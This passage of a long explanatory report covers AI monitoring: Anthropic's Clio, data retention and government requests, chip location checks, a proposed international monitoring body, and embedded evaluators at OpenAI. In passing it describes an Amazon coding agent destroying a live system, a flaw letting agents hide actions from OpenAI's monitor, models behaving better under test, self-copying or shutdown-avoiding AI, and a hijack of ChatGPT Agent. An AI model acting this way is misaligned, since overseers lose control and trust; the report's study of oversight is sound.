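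OpenAI fought these orders and gained nothing from them. They show that a company can keep a promise to delete data only when the law allows it to. Governments can also request records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 requests for user content in the first half of 2026. Zero retention protects users much better, because nobody can order a company to hand over data it never stored.

But the newspaper also had a fair point, because if ChatGPT was copying its articles, most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI was deleting some of it. Deleting records protects users, but it can also protect the company from valid claims. Taking a sample and removing the names is a reasonable compromise if it keeps users anonymous. It may not always do so, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in enough detail to be identified without their names.

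### Learning from conversations without reading them

Anthropic has a method of learning from its records that exposes much less. In December 2024, it described Clio, a system that summarises what large numbers of people do with Claude without showing analysts any single conversation. It works in several steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out private details. The woman's questions might become "asks how couples divide savings in a divorce".
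2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups together descriptions with similar numbers.
3. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, since a tiny group could identify somebody.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details, and arranges the groups under broader topics.
5. Another model checks the summaries for private information that got through.

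An analyst might then see that a growing share of conversations concern money in a divorce. When Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations, the largest group, at over 10% of the total, was about building web and mobile applications. Anthropic also tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

For the woman, this is much better than having a person read her chat, but it still tells the company a lot. Anthropic can see which kinds of work people give Claude, in which languages, and how this changes after a new release. If thousands of lawyers start using Claude to check leases, Anthropic can learn that there is a market for a lease-checking product before the lawyers' software suppliers do. A summary can also affect the interests of a group without identifying anyone in it. For example, the employers of people in one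 profession would like to have a summary showing that many users from that profession are asking how to organise a strike.

Anthropic can still find individuals through Clio. It used the system to discover a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search results, which broke the rules even though no single conversation did. Anthropic removed the accounts, which required someone to be able to trace the pattern back to them. That was a good use of Clio, but it means that users' privacy depends partly on Anthropic's rules about who may trace a group back to its members, and for what purpose.

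### Stronger models for customers who accept monitoring

Monitoring also gives companies something to bargain with. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially on computer security and biology. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that Fable may block questions on these subjects and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. At release, Anthropic offered Mythos only to the US government, partners in a security programme and approved biology researchers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept similar limits on the next version, and describes its users as vetted partners.

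OpenAI has a similar arrangement for computer security, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Security professionals prove who they are and get a model that refuses fewer of their requests. In April 2026, OpenAI warned that access to its more permissive models might be limited for customers who wanted zero data retention.

A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask an AI system for the same thing, such as a program that shows whether a flaw in the hospital's server can be exploited. The company can't tell them apart from the text alone, so it has a good reason to check users' identities and keep logs. An identity check helps, and a log lets the company notice if somebody has stolen the team's password.

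The company then decides who counts as a legitimate defender. A large bank will probably qualify, but a freelance researcher in a poor country may have more trouble. A freelancer who looks for flaws in the AI company's own products would need the company's approval to use its best tool. The logs are also sensitive, because they may show which of the hospital's weaknesses are still unfixed.

Customers can push back if they can switch to another company. Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and wrote that it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. After consulting more than 100 customers, it offered storage in customers' own cloud accounts. Until that is available, eligible customers can use zero retention, though Anthropic can withdraw this at any time and its real-time safety checks still apply. Customers are in a much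 weaker position if they need an ability that only one company's model has.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to enforce its terms of use with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department was using Claude on classified networks and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

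In a statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to give up the two limits. He argued that restricting AI to lawful uses was not enough, because the law already lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. The department replied that mass surveillance was already illegal, that it had no interest in it, and that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk.

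Anthropic sued the government in March, and in court papers the two sides disagreed about how much control the company had over a model the military was already using. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the military was breaking one of its limits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, answered in a sworn declaration that the company had no way to do this. He said it had no remote off switch, could not log in to the military's systems, and could not see what military users typed. Any update, he said, needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

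If Ramasamy was right, the government's fear was unfounded, but Anthropic also couldn't check whether the department was keeping to the terms. It could rely on the contract and on Claude's training to refuse certain requests, and otherwise it had to trust the customer. If an analyst had asked Claude to match a list of names with phone locations, Anthropic wouldn't have seen the request, so it couldn't have known whether he was tracking foreign spies or American protesters.

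OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department at the height of the dispute, claimed to have solved this problem. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety classifiers and security-cleared employees involved, so it could independently verify that the department respected similar limits. This would be an advantage over a written promise. However, the public can't check what the classifiers look for on a classified system, or what OpenAI would do if one raised an alert about such an important customer.

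On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they looked like punishment for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Neither decision settled who should be able to verify how the military uses an AI model.

The dispute makes it hard to give a simple answer about whether companies should see more or less of what their customers do. A company that can read all of it has too much power over most customers. But when the customer is a government, the same access might be one of the few ways anyone outside that government could discover an abuse.

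### Models that run where no company watches

All of this assumes that the model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download such an *open-weight model* and run it without sending the developer any prompts to log. If the woman asked about her divorce using a model on her own computer, a newspaper that sued the developer would find nothing about her in the developer's records, and no company could cut her off or use her questions to design its next product.

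The espionage group could likewise run an open-weight model on its own servers, with no one to notice the pattern, ban the accounts or warn the victims. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because whoever has the weights can retrain it. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The developer also can't recall the weights once people have copied them.

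Open-weight models can still be monitored. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a hosting company, which can keep logs like any other provider. An organisation can also monitor a model it runs itself. If the ministry did this, it could keep its own records, set its own rules and control the stop button. It could even use activation probes, because it would have the weights. It would need staff to operate all this, and someone to check that they weren't reading claimants' letters out of curiosity.

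Open-weight models also limit how much monitoring of closed models can achieve. If the monitoring becomes too intrusive, the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch to open-weight models, while ordinary users mostly stay. This matters less as long as closed models are clearly better at dangerous work, because attackers who switch lose some ability. As that gap shrinks, potential victims have to do more to protect themselves. Hugging Face, for instance, noticed the July attack about a week before OpenAI did, without needing access to the agents' reasoning.

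## What governments gain from monitoring

Police can often get a record of what somebody asked ChatGPT from OpenAI. Governments can also investigate what an AI company is building by tracking the chips, electricity and cloud accounts the work requires. The US government is in the best position to do both, because most of the largest AI companies and the main designer of AI chips are American.

### Conversations that companies already hold

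US Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of a site on the dark web, where software hides people's identities. They knew two prompts that their suspect had given ChatGPT, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. They ordered OpenAI to hand over the name, addresses and payment data of the user who had entered them, along with details of all his other conversations, as heise online's *Precedent* reports. According to Best Lawyers, the warrant, which became public in Maine in autumn 2025, is the first known federal warrant to OpenAI.

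In a *reverse* request, police start with a piece of evidence and look for a suspect, rather than the other way round. This request was narrow, since few people can have typed both prompts. But police could use the same method to demand the names of everyone who had asked a chatbot about a certain protest. For this reason, Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, considers reverse warrants inherently too broad. Reverse requests for phone locations became such a problem that Google stopped storing Android users' location history.

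Under OpenAI's (2026) published rules for government requests, US authorities need at least a subpoena to get account details such as a name, and a warrant to get conversations. A warrant normally requires a judge to find *probable cause*, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, while many subpoenas don't need a judge's approval. The police can also ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek the legal papers they need. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

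US courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires that warrant. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people lose much of their protection against searches for information they have voluntarily given to a company. The Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records in *Carpenter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the court did so because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and the phone creates the records by itself. On 29 June 2026, the court went further in *Chatrie*, holding by six votes to three that police carry out a search when they use a *geofence warrant* to learn from a company whose phones were near a certain place. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes the majority's view that people can reasonably expect such records to be private.

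Chatbot users type their prompts deliberately, so they share them more voluntarily than they share location records. But a conversation about an illness, like a letter, reveals far more than a single location does. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the question of whether the Constitution requires a warrant for these conversations as open. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that a federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, requires one in any case. *Chatrie* makes it more likely that courts will agree on a warrant, but investigators could still obtain conversations with one. In February 2026, a federal court ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, although he had used them to prepare his defence and had shared them with his lawyer. The FBI had found 31 documents recording them when it searched his home, according to Jones Day (2026).

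Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires a judge-approved order under Irish law even for account details. This is stricter than the American rule. A prosecutor in Germany would normally have to go through Ireland using mutual legal assistance, though OpenAI may sometimes answer a foreign order directly. European users may still be less protected than this suggests, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it.

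Requests to OpenAI have grown quickly:

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations and other content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, though the number of people using ChatGPT also grew. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 content cases, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic received two content requests in the same six months and provided data for both. These numbers are very small for services this large.

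But they leave out most of what intelligence agencies do. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can demand conversations as well as account details, and with a *national security letter* it can demand limited information about who a user is. Anthropic publishes the number of these demands only once a year, after a further year's delay and in broad bands. For 2024, it reported between 0 and 99, so the public can't tell whether there were any.

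Companies also send information to the authorities without being asked. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to a US clearing house that works with the police, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Few people would object to this use of monitoring, but it shows that a government can get most of its leads from a company's own alerts. When this happens, the company's definition of a violation matters more to the police than its rules on warrants.

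Monitoring can also help one government learn about another, because an official who uses a foreign company's AI for work may reveal what his own government is doing. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that somebody associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). This is OpenAI's interpretation of one user's requests.

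### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Conversations reveal how people use a finished model. To see a new model coming, governments can look at compute, because training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

If a developer uses 40% of the capacity of 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take almost eight years. To finish quickly, a developer therefore needs a huge cluster. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, and more for cooling, the 100,000 chips would draw over 100 megawatts.

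Such a project leaves traces with many parties. The chipmaker has a record of the order, the electricity company can measure the load, and satellites can photograph the building. If the developer rents the chips, a cloud company has records of the account and payments. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining satellite images, procurement announcements, energy flows and patterns of compute use to track large clusters around the world.

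A *reporting threshold* requires the developer to disclose the training run itself. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission at 10²⁵, which the cluster in the example would reach in three days. From such reports, a government can learn who is training a very large model and roughly how large it is, but little about what the model will be able to do. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations for the same result, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

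Requiring cloud companies to check their customers, as banks do, would fill some of the gaps. If a newly founded firm rented 20,000 chips for three months, the cloud company would have to find out who owned the firm and who was paying. This could expose a secret project or a front for a foreign army, though a developer could split its work between several firms to look smaller. A government that received reports of all these checks would also know every AI developer's plans before the developer's competitors did.

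The US has already moved in this direction for Chinese customers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, an overseas data centre may need a licence to supply significant computing power to a company with headquarters in China, even if the chips are already on site. To comply, a data centre operator in Malaysia has to know who its customers are on behalf of the US government, which neither the operator nor its customers elected.

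Running a finished model is harder to monitor than training one, because many users can each do it with modest hardware. Bollinger and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that every reasoning step by an agent of frontier capability has to pass through a few cloud providers, which they call the most reliable place to look. That may be true of the strongest closed models, but an agent running on an open-weight model in its operator's own data centre would bypass those providers. They acknowledge that outsiders can see much less once AI runs locally.

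### Proving where a chip is

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't help if somebody has smuggled it elsewhere. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way for a chip to prove roughly where it is. A trusted *landmark server* at a known location sends it a message. The chip answers with a digital signature that only that chip can produce, and the server measures how long the answer took:

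greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space, and about 200 km through optical fibre. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore, and the server receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. In that time, a signal can travel at most 800 km through fibre, there and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. Even at the full speed of light, it would have to be within 600 km. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

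A slow answer proves much less, since it could come from a smuggled chip or from a legal one on a congested network. Smugglers can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light, so they would have to extract the chip's secret key to fake a nearby location. The method is also imprecise near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so the area within 400 km of it includes a good deal of Chinese territory. Landmark servers closer to the chip, or several around it, would narrow the area.

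#### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept regular on-site audits, or certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

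The chip industry's objections have become harder to believe. In March, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

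Nvidia had already described a similar program in December 2025, an optional one that customers could install to check the health and inventory of their chips. It could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the program, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some overseas cloud companies. Its chief executive was about to testify in Congress on how Nvidia chips had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department will use the program for audits and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans physical checks. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that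 Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses.

Within a year, a tool for customers' own maintenance became a way to enforce American export controls. Nvidia and the department can now see part of other countries' computing infrastructure, but those countries can't see American infrastructure in return.

#### China's summons of Nvidia

China had objected to this possibility before Nvidia announced the software. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' demand for tracking, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could already locate its chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely.

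The regulator offered no public evidence that anyone could switch off an H20, and it may have had other motives, such as promoting Chinese chips. But its worry about tracking looks fairly reasonable in hindsight, and a foreign buyer can't easily check a promise that a tool only reports a location.

The Chip Security Act itself would not give the US a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of it, claims that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the law as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, so Nvidia could still add one. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a chip by withholding one, so if that bill passes, China's regulator will have been wrong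 mainly about when the US would get a kill switch.

### Verifying an agreement to slow down

Suppose the US and China agreed that neither would allow a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Each would want proof that the other was complying, which would take several steps:

1. Both states declare their large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Each compares the other's list with satellite images, electricity use and sales records, to look for sites that are missing.
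3. Inspectors or location checks confirm that the declared chips are still where they should be.
4. Records from the chips show how much computing each job used. Inspectors could have a state repeat a random part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result.

The second step is the hardest. If a state owned two million chips and hid 5% of them, the hidden 100,000 could finish a forbidden training run in a month. Location checks don't solve this, because they cover only chips that respond to them. Chips made in China wouldn't respond to Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia sold many of its own chips before it had software for location checks. Satellite images and power-line monitoring are therefore likely to matter more than anything on the chip, at least at first.

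China would not trust readings from servers that an American company runs, as the summons suggests, and the US would not trust meters that China had built and could adjust. In civilian nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its own cameras and seals inside state-owned plants. Something similar could work for data centres if both sides examined the equipment before installing it and received the same readings. But a sensor that can count operations might also help a spy learn what a rival is training or find a military data centre. Equipment that reported only whether a job had exceeded the limit would be safer, but it would give inspectors less evidence for detecting cheating.

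The political steps taken in 2026 don't provide any of this equipment. A letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) can make the case for slowing down, but it can't give inspectors access to a data centre. The US–China channel of September gives the two governments a way to talk about AI incidents, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an agent like those in the Hugging Face attack broke into a Chinese network. But the channel doesn't let either side verify what the other tells it, and a government can choose not to mention an incident.

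### A proposed international monitoring body

In a June 2026 paper, Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would look for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. They would not wait for governments to agree before creating it. Governments, universities, civil society groups and individual researchers would contribute information, mostly from public sources. The body would have no power to regulate or to respond to emergencies. The paper draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation.

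The body would start by collecting conversations that users have published in which an AI system lies or schemes, searching internet records for systems that open unexpected connections or copy themselves to new servers, and comparing what AI systems tell their operators with what they do. It would also include small cases, such as one in December 2025 when an Amazon coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage.

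The July attack was a hard test for this idea, only weeks after the paper appeared. The best evidence was in OpenAI's trajectories and Hugging Face's server logs, neither of which was public. A body working from public sources might have noticed odd connections, but it would have had trouble linking them to OpenAI. Bollinger and colleagues accept this limit in general terms, writing that open sources can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that only regulation is likely to open the private records in the long run. The body would probably be more useful for counting incidents over the years than for stopping one.

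Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the body would need about $50 million for its first two to three years. They want the money to come mainly from charitable foundations, so that the body doesn't depend on AI companies or on one government. But foundations don't answer to voters either, and most of those that fund AI safety are in the US and Britain. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want to limit the share that any one donor or region may contribute.

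They also warn that the body itself "would become a high-value target". Spies could steal what it had gathered about AI companies and their weaknesses, and an AI system trying to avoid shutdown might attack it. Publishing its methods would teach others how to evade them, so Bollinger and colleagues want to share the most detailed ones only with selected specialists. This weakens the case for a body open to everyone, because outsiders can't easily check an alarm if they aren't allowed to know what triggered it.

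### Watching AI and watching people

Evidence about AI systems is often also evidence about people. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a full monitoring system should also look for unusual financial activity and for extremists who may be seeking access to AI. They discuss treating a lack of online history as a possible sign that a "person" is an AI agent, but note that this also describes people who care about their privacy. A government with this system could use it to monitor dissidents without changing much of the software.

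Something like this has happened with other government systems. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that states use, including licence-plate readers in the US, facial recognition vans in Britain and China's policing platform IJOP. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. In some cases staff did not follow the rules on human review, so it gave no protection, and in some cases administrative data was reused for law enforcement and political punishment. The researchers had expected these features to differ between democracies and autocracies.

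None of the six systems was built to keep AI under control, and Sania and colleagues chose them partly because there was public information about them in English, so the study can't show how often such reuse happens. But some AI monitoring meets the conditions the study identifies as making reuse easy, because its records of conversations are detailed, searchable and linked to a name. Data collected to catch a bioterrorist would be just as useful for finding strike organisers. Bostrom's surveillance system carries the same danger on a larger scale.

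Human review may not be an effective safeguard. Bollinger and colleagues cite documented cases of AI-assisted military targeting in which officers approved the system's output in as little as 20 seconds. An official who has to approve hundreds of flagged conversations a day would be under similar pressure to work quickly, and would be less afraid of making a mistake.

Location checks on chips seem much less dangerous to citizens than monitoring their conversations with AI, because the checks show where a processor is but not what anyone asked the AI running on it. A government that wants to control AI while learning little about its people should therefore prefer to monitor chips and large training runs, and request conversations only with a warrant for a particular person.

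### Courts and voters

The best argument for government monitoring is that governments answer to courts and voters, while companies answer mainly to their owners. Nobody outside OpenAI had any part in its decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. If a public authority had made that choice under a published rule, a parliament could have questioned the officials and changed the rule. *Chatrie* shows that a court can limit the police even when a company already holds the data, and a defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

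This argument is strong for ordinary criminal cases, where a judge sees the request first and the suspect usually learns of it later. Companies face some limits too, since customers can sue them or leave, but users can't vote out OpenAI's management.

The argument is much weaker for national security demands. A person who never learns of a demand can't challenge it, and voters can't judge the practice if all they know is that there were between 0 and 99 demands. The argument also assumes that governments obey their courts and hold fair elections. A government that wanted to stay in power unlawfully could use the same records to help identify opponents before they organised.

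Democratic accountability fails almost completely for people abroad. The operator of a Malaysian data centre can't vote in the United States, though the Commerce Department may audit its chips and restrict its customers. A European company that builds its business on an American model has much the same problem. Its own government can negotiate on its behalf or help pay for alternatives, but until those exist, the company depends on decisions by the US government, which has very few obligations to it.

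## Who is allowed to check the companies

Courts and voters can hold a company to account only if somebody outside it can find out what happened. In AI monitoring, the developer holds most of the evidence. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face attack is unusually detailed, but OpenAI chose what to put in it. Outsiders can check such an account for contradictions, but they can't tell whether it leaves anything out.

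The industry's main answer is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records or staff. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced its first agreements, which give evaluators much less access than Altman had promised.

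### Testing a finished model

Outside testing, which used to happen mostly on nearly finished models shortly before release, can find serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. The testers had access only because OpenAI voluntarily agreed to it.

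Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of this kind come too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can learn this by testing the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

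Apollo, a research organisation that studies deception by AI models, would gain work if companies accepted this argument, but the July attack supports it. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would never have happened. The missing monitoring was a fault in OpenAI's procedures, and a tester with access only to the model could not have found it.

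METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

This statement is useful because METR had seen the redacted material, and readers can't judge a redaction without seeing what was removed. However, it covers only material that METR received. A company can also keep an evaluator from reaching a conclusion by withholding the relevant record entirely, which leaves nothing to redact.

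### What the companies agreed to

METR and Redwood ran into this problem at OpenAI in the summer, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, but they ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had accepted the first set, their report would have been less complete, and they might not have known it.

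The two organisations also each had one researcher test OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told the organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but they did not verify this.

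Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's pledge. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. It also says many details were still undecided.

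On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations: Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. The terms differ considerably:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Money and equipment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March | The most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR states whether redactions affected its conclusions |
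| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, six days | About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI gave about $400,000 worth of computing | OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI lent devices that never left its premises | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
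| Accenture at Anthropic | Access "comparable to an employee's", with details still open in September | Anthropic pays Accenture; each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff | OpenAI provides tools and computing | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
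| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the models' internal activity | Goodfire brings its own analysis software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and misalignment alerts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
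| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected safety tests and many transcripts | Transluce works unpaid; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Nothing on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions |

Apollo and METR have the most valuable access for judging whether the monitoring works, because both can see monitoring records as well as the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo can test the last claim properly, the public will have its first outside answer to a question that OpenAI has so far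 mostly answered itself.

METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can decide what to search for and which experiments to run, but only within one training run. It also hopes to test the monitors again, though Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of this second assessment was still under discussion.

Under its terms, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. If a model like the one behind most of the July attack showed the same tendencies in Transluce's tests, the public would not learn this from its report. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may well act on it, but it is part of the organisation under review.

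### How close this is to an employee's access

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access falls short of Altman's promise and is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

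Critics have objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also points out that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

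These limits matter because some failures leave little trace in the models' records. For example, a transcript of the agents' work can't show why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June. The answer would be in the staff's messages or memories, and an evaluator who doesn't know these people exist can't ask to interview them.

Apollo also can't freely publish what it learns from conversations. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, since the engineer could be mistaken, but it could also let OpenAI keep a true and embarrassing statement out of the report.

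Mother Jones adds that METR asked for more than it got. In October, METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR's proposal. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.)

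OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Anthropic, too, says no standards exist for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

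The lack of standards explains why the two companies might start with a pilot, but not why Altman promised employee-like access, since there were no standards in September either. Mowshowitz seems fair in welcoming the agreements, which nobody forced OpenAI to make, while saying plainly that they do not meet the pledge. Anthropic has promised similar access in writing but has published less about the terms, so it is too early to say whether it has kept its promise any better.

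### Trade secrets and the right to publish

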